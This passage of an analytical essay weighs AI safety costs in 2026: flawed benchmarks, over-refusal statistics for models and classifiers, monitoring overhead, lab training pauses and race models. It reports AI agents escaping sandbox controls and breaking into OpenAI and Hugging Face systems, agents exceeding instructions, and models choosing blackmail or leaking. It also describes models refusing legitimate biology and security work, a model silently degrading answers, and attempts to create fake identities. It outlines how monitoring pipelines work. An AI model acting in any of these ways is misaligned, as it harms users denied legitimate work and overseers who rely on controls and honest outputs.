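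Two of the benchmarks also had flaws that could mislead a buyer. R-Judge asks a model to label records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets the first right 52.7 percent of the time and the second every time:

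F1 = 2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

This beats five of the 21 models, all of which attempted to tell the records apart. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, has the opposite problem, because it counts a failed attempt as safe. The safest model on that test was Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable in the group, and some of its score may have come from attempting harmful tasks and failing.

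After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that the company behind a model accounted for about a third of the variation in blackmail and leaking, and for more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI's o3-mini chose to blackmail or leak in 1 percent of its decisions, and Mistral Large in 85 percent. The researchers couldn't determine what the companies did differently, but models with similar knowledge scores often differed greatly in safety.

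## Whether safeguards on released models block legitimate work

A model can keep all its capability through safety training and still be useless to someone whose question it won't answer. If the question is legitimate and only looks dangerous, this is called over-refusal. Sometimes the model refuses because of its training, and sometimes a separate filter blocks an answer the model would have given. Most of these filters are *classifiers*, programs that sort dangerous requests and answers from safe ones.

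According to published rates, trained refusals now block very few legitimate requests. Classifiers block far more, at least in biology and cybersecurity, so two people who disagree about whether safeguards get in the way may be citing rates for different safeguards.

### Refusals by the model

Researchers measure over-refusal by writing harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many the model refuses. *XSTest* (2023), an early test of this kind, found that several leading models were too sensitive to particular words. One version of Meta's Llama 2 wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon and called the question "not meaningful". System prompts, the instructions a developer puts before a conversation, changed these refusals, but not reliably. In 2024, OR-Bench extended the approach to about 80,000 machine-written requests.

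Newer models make far fewer such mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests in seven languages and 16 sensitive subject areas. Anthropic tested each model without a system prompt through its API, the connection software developers use. It also tested most of them with the system prompt from its chat site, claude.ai.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai |
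|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

The weights stay the same within each row, so the table shows the effect of the system prompt. The prompt made Fable 5.1 almost 5 points safer but also raised over-refusal by about a third of a point, which is a real but small trade-off. On claude.ai, Sonnet 5 refused over four times as many harmless requests as Fable 5.1 and handled slightly fewer harmful ones safely, so it had room to improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. Anthropic found that in cyber-related coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

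A score of zero probably means that the test has become too easy. Models refuse legitimate specialist work much more often. *BioFirewall* (2026) used three Claude models to screen 844 biological records for toxins, which is itself safety work. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6 percent of the harmless records and Opus 4.8 with 6.6 percent. Haiku 4.5 refused none of them, but it also failed to identify any toxins. If a refusal counts as an alarm, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 both caught 83 percent of the toxins, but Sonnet 5 raised nearly five times as many false alarms, so most of its over-refusal added no safety.

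Content moderation raises a similar problem, since moderation tools have to read abuse to remove it. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for this work, found that OpenAI's small open model GPT-oss 20B failed to give a usable answer in more than 90 percent of cases, usually because it returned nothing. *GMP* attributes this to safety training, which is plausible, but an empty answer doesn't show why the model failed. Neither test is much evidence about the average user, but both show that an average can be badly wrong for a particular job.

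### Blocks by classifiers

Anthropic ran the tests in the table without the classifiers it uses on real traffic, so the 0 percent for Fable 5.1 does not reflect what customers experience. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards start with a *probe*, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. It screens all traffic and sends anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. If the conversation is blocked, an older, less capable Claude model answers in most products. The customer then gets a worse answer rather than none, which a test that counts only refusals can miss.

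When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and would trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure covered every kind of trigger, so the title of the Executive Brief's article, *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, misstated the company's claim. But some users did report blocks on their first message, and the article links the research scientist Mike Famulare to the complaint.

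Outside testers found that the blocks were concentrated in a few subjects. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of its tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Without classifiers, the same model had refused only 0.01 percent of harmless requests in Anthropic's test. Anthropic may have intended to block some of Vals AI's questions, so not all of those refusals were necessarily over-refusals, but a biologist asking the same questions would have been blocked either way.

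The blocks also affect ordinary programming. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, yet Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic attributed the gap to its cyber safeguards, and says the tasks involved no cybersecurity. The loss is larger than most losses from careful safety training, though the benchmarks differ. It is also easier to undo, because the capability is still in the weights.

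In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, Mowshowitz defends the blocks. He argues that Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos, so the alternative was using Opus all the time instead of 5 percent of the time. This argument is good for a programmer who rarely triggers the classifiers but much weaker for a biologist who triggers them constantly, especially since Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

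Anthropic expected blocks on harmless requests to become rarer after the launch, and its later figures suggest they did. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing in November, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60 percent and biology blocks down about 40 percent. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks prevented no harm, and the company could make the model more useful without making it less safe. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks.

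### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter will mostly stop legitimate requests if harmful ones are rare enough. Suppose a lab receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others (all invented numbers). It therefore stops 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones:

share of flags that are right = 90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9 percent

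For half its flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about nine legitimate requests per million. Ordinary tests don't reveal this problem because they contain so many harmful examples. *BioFirewall*'s rates imply that more than half of its records were toxins, and with that mix about 93 percent of Opus 4.8's alarms were right. At the same detection and error rates, the lab's 10 million requests would produce about 800,000 false alarms.

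False alarms fall more heavily on users whose legitimate requests resemble dangerous ones. A vaccine researcher's question, for example, may look very much like a request for a pathogen. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million requests come from biologists and security specialists, and nearly all the false alarms fall on them. The filter blocks one legitimate request in a thousand across all users, but one in ten for these specialists. A specialist who sends 20 requests a day would then have about an 88 percent chance of being blocked at least once that day.

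A filter can be worth using even if most of its flags are wrong. The one in the example stops about 111 legitimate requests for every harmful one. If each block wastes five minutes of a legitimate user's time, stopping one harmful request takes roughly nine hours of other people's time. That is far too much for preventing a rude joke, but it could be worthwhile for preventing help with starting an epidemic, even if very few of the blocked requests would ever have led to one. It would not be worthwhile if the people behind those requests could easily get the same help elsewhere. The calculation favours strict filters for the most severe harms and lenient ones for everything else, but it depends on estimates that critics and defenders of worst-case safety disagree about.

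### What the classifiers cost

Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* are the best-documented filters of this kind. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which it calls a constitution. A language model then generates examples of both to train the classifiers. In the 2025 version, one classifier screened the user's input and another the model's output.

*Exstill* (2026), which reviews how leading labs screen their traffic, gives the published costs of this version and its successor:

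| Version | Effect on refusals | Added computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 version | 0.38 percentage points more refusals on claude.ai traffic | 23.7% |
| Successor | 0.05% of harmless queries refused, over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | About 1%, estimated on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic |

In the example with 10 million requests, the 2025 version would add about 38,000 refusals, while its successor would refuse about 5,000 harmless requests. The comparison is rough because the traffic came from different models. The saving in computing is at least as important to a lab. With an overhead of 23.7 percent, a company needs nearly a quarter more computing power to serve the same customers, while an overhead of 1 percent would be negligible.

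Screening in two stages, as Fable's cyber safeguards do, explains how a filter can be both cheap and accurate. Suppose the filter in the example is only the first stage. It passes about 10,090 requests to a slower and better classifier, which clears 99 percent of the legitimate ones and keeps 95 percent of the harmful ones. About 100 legitimate and 86 harmful requests remain blocked, so nearly half the blocks are now right. The expensive classifier has read only one request in a thousand. (Real stages do less well than this if they tend to make the same mistakes.)

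Better training data can also reduce the trade-off between safety and usefulness. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that adding examples from the list of harmless subjects made the classifiers more than 40 percent more robust, probably because examples of ordinary chemistry help a classifier distinguish it from the dangerous kind. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also reduced false alarms by finding harmless subjects that an earlier version had blocked, adding them to the list and retraining. So part of the apparent trade-off came from training classifiers on too few examples of legitimate work.

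Fable 5's classifiers triggered in up to 5 percent of sessions, a hundred times the successor's rate. Part of the difference may come from counting by session rather than by request. If a session contains 50 requests and each has a 0.1 percent chance of triggering a classifier, about 5 percent of sessions will trigger one. Fable 5 also deliberately blocks a much wider range of work. Labs that add other kinds of monitoring must pay for that too. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI watches for misaligned behaviour whenever its Astra model uses tools for outside customers, at what the company calls a significant computing cost.

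### Biologists, defenders and AI researchers

Better classifiers can't remove the whole problem, as security work shows. To find out whether a flaw is serious, a defender may need to write an attack that exploits it. A criminal could ask for the same attack in the same words, and a filter that reads only the text couldn't tell the two requests apart.

Anthropic tries to block uses that help attackers more than defenders. It lets Fable 5.1 search for flaws in source code, the version of a program that people write and read, because defenders usually have it and outside attackers often don't. Its safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, the version that computers run. The company accepts that some people have innocent reasons for searching compiled programs. A hospital engineer, for example, might be checking an old device whose maker has gone out of business.

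Anthropic's own tests confirm that its safeguards block some legitimate defensive work. It collected cybersecurity conversations from two older Claude models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, such as fixing a known flaw or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5's had, but more than Opus 5's did. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable. Because the classifiers triggered so consistently on cybersecurity tests, Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, the older model behind it, and a defender without special access gained almost nothing from the new model.

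Blocking legitimate security work can make the public less safe as well as inconvenience specialists. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can give defenders an advantage over attackers. A filter that blocks defenders wastes part of that period. The same document warns that these AI abilities also help criminals steal credentials and exploit flaws, so removing the filters would not solve the problem.

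AI researchers complained about a different safeguard on Fable 5. Anthropic worried that the model would help other developers build powerful AI faster without comparable safeguards, so it limited Fable's effectiveness on work such as building systems for pre-training. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls this "the damaging part of the safety story". Users received a notice when the biology or cybersecurity classifiers triggered, but not when these limits applied. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* gives Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and quotes the developer Clay Merritt's complaint that Fable "silently sabotages its answers".

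Merritt had a point, even though the share was small. A researcher who gets a refusal can switch to another model, but one who gets a secretly worse answer may abandon a good idea because the experiment failed. Anthropic soon promised to make the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff", it said in a statement to *Wired* that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The change let affected researchers know about the limits but didn't remove them.

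### Answering the safe part

A model can help with part of a request instead of refusing it entirely. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced *safe completions* with GPT-5, a method that trains a model to give as much help as it safely can. Older refusal training taught a model to comply or refuse based on its judgment of the request, whereas safe-completion training rewards helpful answers that follow the safety rules and penalises answers that break them. For example, a model asked about an infectious disease might explain how the disease spreads and how vaccines work but leave out laboratory instructions.

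OpenAI compared the method with refusal training and reported that it made models more helpful, and safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. The remaining mistakes were also less severe. This makes sense, because a model trained to judge requests can give a seriously harmful answer when someone makes a harmful purpose sound innocent. The stated purpose matters less when the model is trained to make the answer itself safe.

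However, it can be hard to say where the safe part of an answer ends. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's API test, but it had the lowest safety score in the table, mainly because of its answers about illegal drugs. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but then gave specific details on how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and counted many answers of this kind as failures, including some that discouraged drug use. A public health worker might consider the same answers good practice. Part of the measured trade-off between safety and helpfulness therefore depends on who writes the grading rules.

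Safe completions help a student who needs the general explanation much more than a professional who needs the omitted details. A toxicologist may need the exact dose, and a security tester may need a working exploit. Safe completions also can't help anyone whose conversation a classifier has already blocked.

### Fuller access for vetted users

The text of a request often can't show who is asking, so some labs check the person or organization. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same model, with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable. Anyone can use Fable, and organizations doing beneficial work can apply for Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program or the Cyber Verification Program. Vetting also changes the base rate of malicious users. If almost none of the vetted users are malicious, a strict filter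 on their requests would block a lot of research and very few attacks.

People with access to Mythos 5.2 can gain a lot from it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Anthropic that the model did roughly twice as well as Mythos 5.1 on its measures of flaw discovery. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a biology exercise in which graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the time was saved on plans that probably wouldn't have worked. Still, biologists using Fable 5.2 may be missing a good deal, because they get the older Opus 5 for most research tasks.

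Access has widened over the year. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. The model's system card said it would be included in the cyber programme "in the near future". By November both programmes had expanded. Businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also have Mythos scan their code through Claude Security, even if they haven't joined the cyber programme. OpenAI is also trying to attract defenders. Its *Security* news page lists a September announcement titled "Daybreak for Frontline Defenders", and in November the company introduced a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber.

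These programmes suit organizations that know they need to apply and can document what they do, as a university laboratory or a security firm probably can. Applying is harder for a student, an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software, although attackers are just as interested in flaws in that software. Vetting also does not help a programmer whose ordinary task triggers a cyber classifier by mistake. That person has no special purpose to verify and needs a more accurate classifier. Opening the programmes to more people will help some of those now left out, but each approval risks trusting the wrong person or having an approved account stolen.

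## How much time and computing power safety takes at the leading labs

A filter that blocks a vaccine researcher delays that customer. Safety work also takes up the lab's time, often long before customers see a model, because engineers have to test the model, secure the computers it runs on and sometimes stop training it. Labs used to say little about how much time this work took. In 2026 OpenAI published enough for a rough record, though most of the figures are OpenAI's own.

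### Delays before 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did OpenAI little harm, since it had no product to sell.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023. OpenAI said it had spent six months making the model safer and more aligned. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests and 40 percent more likely to give factual answers. That work improved both safety and quality, so not all of the time was lost to safety.

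Testing became shorter as competition grew. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient. That may be true, but running known attacks automatically doesn't help testers think of new ones sooner.

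OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a new provision under which OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A less careful competitor could therefore lead OpenAI to relax its own safeguards.

### The break-in and the August pause

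Anthropic had the first long delay of 2026, withholding Mythos from the general public between February and June. OpenAI's delays began after an accident.

In July OpenAI tested internally how well its agents could attack computer systems, with safeguards reduced to show the models' full abilities. The agents got past the controls isolating them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* adds that researchers later found a message board the agents had built for themselves.

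OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, and its engineers then went through the remaining jobs one at a time.

In early August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, its next major model. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier lab had publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

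The fullest account is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was still holding back its largest planned run while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. A significant number of other jobs were waiting for engineers to move them into more secure environments, and safety and alignment work had priority. The company wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

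OpenAI did not say how much money the "great cost" amounted to, but the dates of the delays are known. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. The main runs therefore lost between two weeks and two months.

Liu (刘, 2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes online commenters who doubted the explanation and suspected marketing, or a new way for labs to excuse training runs that had gone badly. From outside, a pause for safety looks much like a pause after a bad training run. OpenAI did have other problems. In 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Time* cover story, Altman admits that the company had fallen behind where it wanted to be in products and pre-training research.

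But the break-in was real, and it happened to another company. The pause also came at a bad time for OpenAI's business. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, which disappointed investors who wanted it to catch up with Anthropic. A struggling company might rather cite safety than admit a technical failure, but it also has more to lose by waiting.

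### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of inference because the model must attempt each task many times.

This is easy to misread as 20 percent of all OpenAI's computing power. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power and uses 40 of them for inference that it has to monitor (invented numbers):

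monitoring = 0.20 × 40 = 8 units

The lab then spends 8 percent of its computing power on monitoring. OpenAI hasn't published the share it monitors, and says the overhead varies a lot between jobs.

The monitoring works in stages, like Fable's cyber safeguards. Probes check the model at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. When an alert is in the most serious category, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

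Anthropic's newer filters for chat traffic add only about 1 percent to the computing power used. Monitoring agents probably takes more, because a break-in can consist of many steps that each look harmless, and detecting it requires reading much more than one question and answer.

Computing power is also scarce. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity. At such times, monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise serve paying customers.

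OpenAI gets useful but incomplete results from this. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

Monitoring still seems a small burden compared with what happened without it. According to 爱范儿, OpenAI admitted that it already had a warning tool that could read its models' reasoning, but had not switched it on because it underestimated the models. Based on later tests, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its released products in July would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI lost weeks of frontier research partly because it took too little care with one set of tests, and counting all of that time as a delay caused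 by safety would overstate how much safety slows research.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, calls for structured safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. Preparing it would delay the start of each run but might prevent some unplanned stops.

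### Three versions of Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, after concluding that the model had reached the Critical level but that its safeguards were good enough. By then, the company had built a test that gave agents very hard hacking tasks and let them cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects for the improvement, so the pause alone did not produce it.

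On September 25 OpenAI stopped training its latest models for the second time in three months, according to the Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). The company had just disclosed that agents searching federal government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again.

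Three days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. Safety and capability did conflict in this case, because customers want a persistent agent, but an agent that won't give up may look for a way around a restriction.

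Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that people had expected GPT-6.1 in October. OpenAI released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better Astra. According to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, GPT-6.2 scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-6.1 would have scored.

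The table compares these delays. The last column is a judgement about whether a lab that cared only about its customers and legal liability would have waited too.

| Delay | Length | Main reason | Would a lab unconcerned about catastrophe have waited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full model (2019) | 9 months | Fake news and spam | Probably not |
| GPT-4 (2022–23) | About 6 months | Safety, accuracy and control | For much of that time |
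| Mythos, general release (2026) | About 4 months | Cyberattacks by users | Probably for less time |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning (summer 2026) | 2 weeks | Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes |
| OpenAI's largest run (2026) | Until August 28 | Security, and evidence of alignment | Probably for less time |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | 2½ to 7 weeks, until GPT-6.2 | Unauthorized behaviour | Probably |

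Critics of worst-case safety can fairly cite Mythos and part of the wait for the largest run. The other delays of 2026 are weaker examples, because a company whose software has broken into another company's computers would stop and fix it even if nobody there worried about superintelligence.

### Did the frontier slow down?

For a few weeks, concern about safety seemed to slow progress at the leading labs. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier was "sort of paused", and compared it with a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had released a new frontier model for nearly two months.

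Meta and Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's slowdown with the position of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who argued that the real danger was concentrating AI in a few companies. Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary.

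Anthropic's answer was a little too confident. The UK AI Security Institute had recently recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests don't show how often either model would misbehave in normal use, but they give no reason to think that only OpenAI had a problem.

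The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On November 9, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that month that this put the best score above its earlier trend. At the old rate, a five-point gain would have taken a little over four months, but this one came only about two months after GPT-6 Astra's release.

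It is tempting to conclude that the pauses cost nothing. But the index couldn't have detected them. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress are worth:

14 × 2 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.5 points

A loss that small would be undetectable among the jumps from one model to the next. The index also follows the best model from any company, and Anthropic set the new record, so OpenAI could have stopped work for the whole autumn without lowering the index.

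The old trend is also the wrong comparison if AI's help with research was already speeding up progress, as Amodei believes. Suppose the best score would have reached 177 by November without any pauses. Then the pauses cost three points, and the frontier still ended up above the old trend. (Nobody knows whether the right number is 177, 174 or something else.)

November may have been too early to see an effect. According to Liu, Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Any effect of the September halt would come even later.

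OpenAI's internal records would be better evidence. The company has decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. If that curve flattened in August, the pause probably slowed OpenAI's progress. The evidence so far shows that OpenAI lost weeks on particular runs and releases, but that any slowdown across the frontier was too small to show up in a public index.

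### A lead is a budget of time

The harm a delay does to a lab depends on how far ahead the lab is. A lab three months ahead of its nearest rival can spend two months on safety and still come first, but if it spends four, it comes second.

A pause usually costs less than its full length, because some research carries on. If a share *r* of a lab's normal progress continues during a delay of *d* months, then:

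remaining lead = starting lead − *d* × (1 − *r*)

If the lab keeps progressing at half its usual speed during four months of safety work, it loses only two months of its three-month lead. OpenAI's smaller-scale training in August would have had this effect. If the rival also pauses, the lead may not shrink at all.

Anthropic's treatment of Mythos fits this picture, since Amodei said the delay used up much of a lead of several months. OpenAI's pause fits it poorly, since 爱范儿 describes OpenAI as behind Anthropic in both revenue and models that summer, so it had no lead to use up.

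The best-known formal version is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013). In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI is safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

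Suppose there are two teams, both know everything, and the leader's capability is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of a safe victory. If it stays behind instead, the leader builds a safe AI with probability *s*, and the second team values this at (1 − *e*)*s*. It is content to stay behind as long as:

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

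The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety level to 0.4. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

As with the time budget, a lab's lead limits how much it can put into safety, but here it can put in more if its rivals are less opposed to it winning. Adding teams reduces safety because it shrinks the lead. If every team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. When enmity between the teams is complete, the winner's average safety equals this gap.

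Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information about capability makes the race more dangerous in their model. When two teams in complete enmity know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. When everyone's capability is public, the average falls to a third. Teams that discover they are close together cut safety almost to nothing, and the occasional team with a big lead doesn't add enough safety to offset this.

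The model leaves out a lot that mattered in 2026. It includes only one prize and one kind of disaster, which ruins everyone equally. It doesn't include accidents that embarrass a single company, or customers, employees and government officials who might punish carelessness before the race ends. Those pressures are probably one reason OpenAI paused even though it had no lead. I expect the model to describe labs better when accidents are rare or secret than in the months after a famous one.

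### How better safety methods can lead to more risk

In later models, as in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a developer chooses how to divide its effort between safety and performance. Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and others studying such models have found that better safety methods can lead labs to take more risk, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two equal labs can each release a model now or wait for more safety work. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning the market. If only one releases now, its chance is 70 percent. Releasing now carries a 40 percent risk of disaster, and waiting carries 5 percent. Each lab wants the best chance of winning without causing a disaster. If its rival waits, its options are:

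release now: 0.70 × 0.60 = 42 percent

wait: 0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5 percent

So it waits, and the risk stays at 5 percent. Then somebody invents a method that halves both risks, to 20 and 2.5 percent:

release now: 0.70 × 0.80 = 56 percent

wait: 0.50 × 0.975 = 48.75 percent

The lab and its rival now both release immediately, so the improvement in safety methods has raised the risk from 5 percent to 20 percent. Neither lab benefits, because each has a 40 percent chance of winning safely, which is lower than if both had waited.

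This isn't a reason to stop safety research. If the method had cut the risk of releasing now from 40 percent to 4, everyone would have been safer however the labs behaved. But it does mean a better result on a safety test may overstate how much safer the world has become. Astra may be an example. It has much more dangerous cyber skills than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI was willing to release it partly because it did far better on the company's tests of unauthorized behaviour.

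### OpenAI on holding back alone

In the example, both labs would do better if each could rely on the other to wait. By September OpenAI was asking for something like this. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting Altman discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival labs, though agreement might be hard to reach. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that technical work inside individual labs would not be enough and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

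On November 30, OpenAI made a more specific proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of that post, its central argument is that a lab that holds back on its own can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models had hurt its competitive position. It did not estimate by how much, and it has an obvious interest in persuading its rivals to accept the same setback.

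Under the proposal, labs would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold, but it hasn't said where the first threshold should be or what a lab would have to do to pass.

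If labs shared perplexity scores, each would also learn how close its rivals are. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, that knowledge makes labs cut safety. An agreement needs some such measure, so the labs would have to publish their scores and be bound by the thresholds at about the same time. If they published first and argued about the thresholds for a year, they could end up in a closer and more dangerous race than before.

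## Whether worst-case concern draws away people, money and attention

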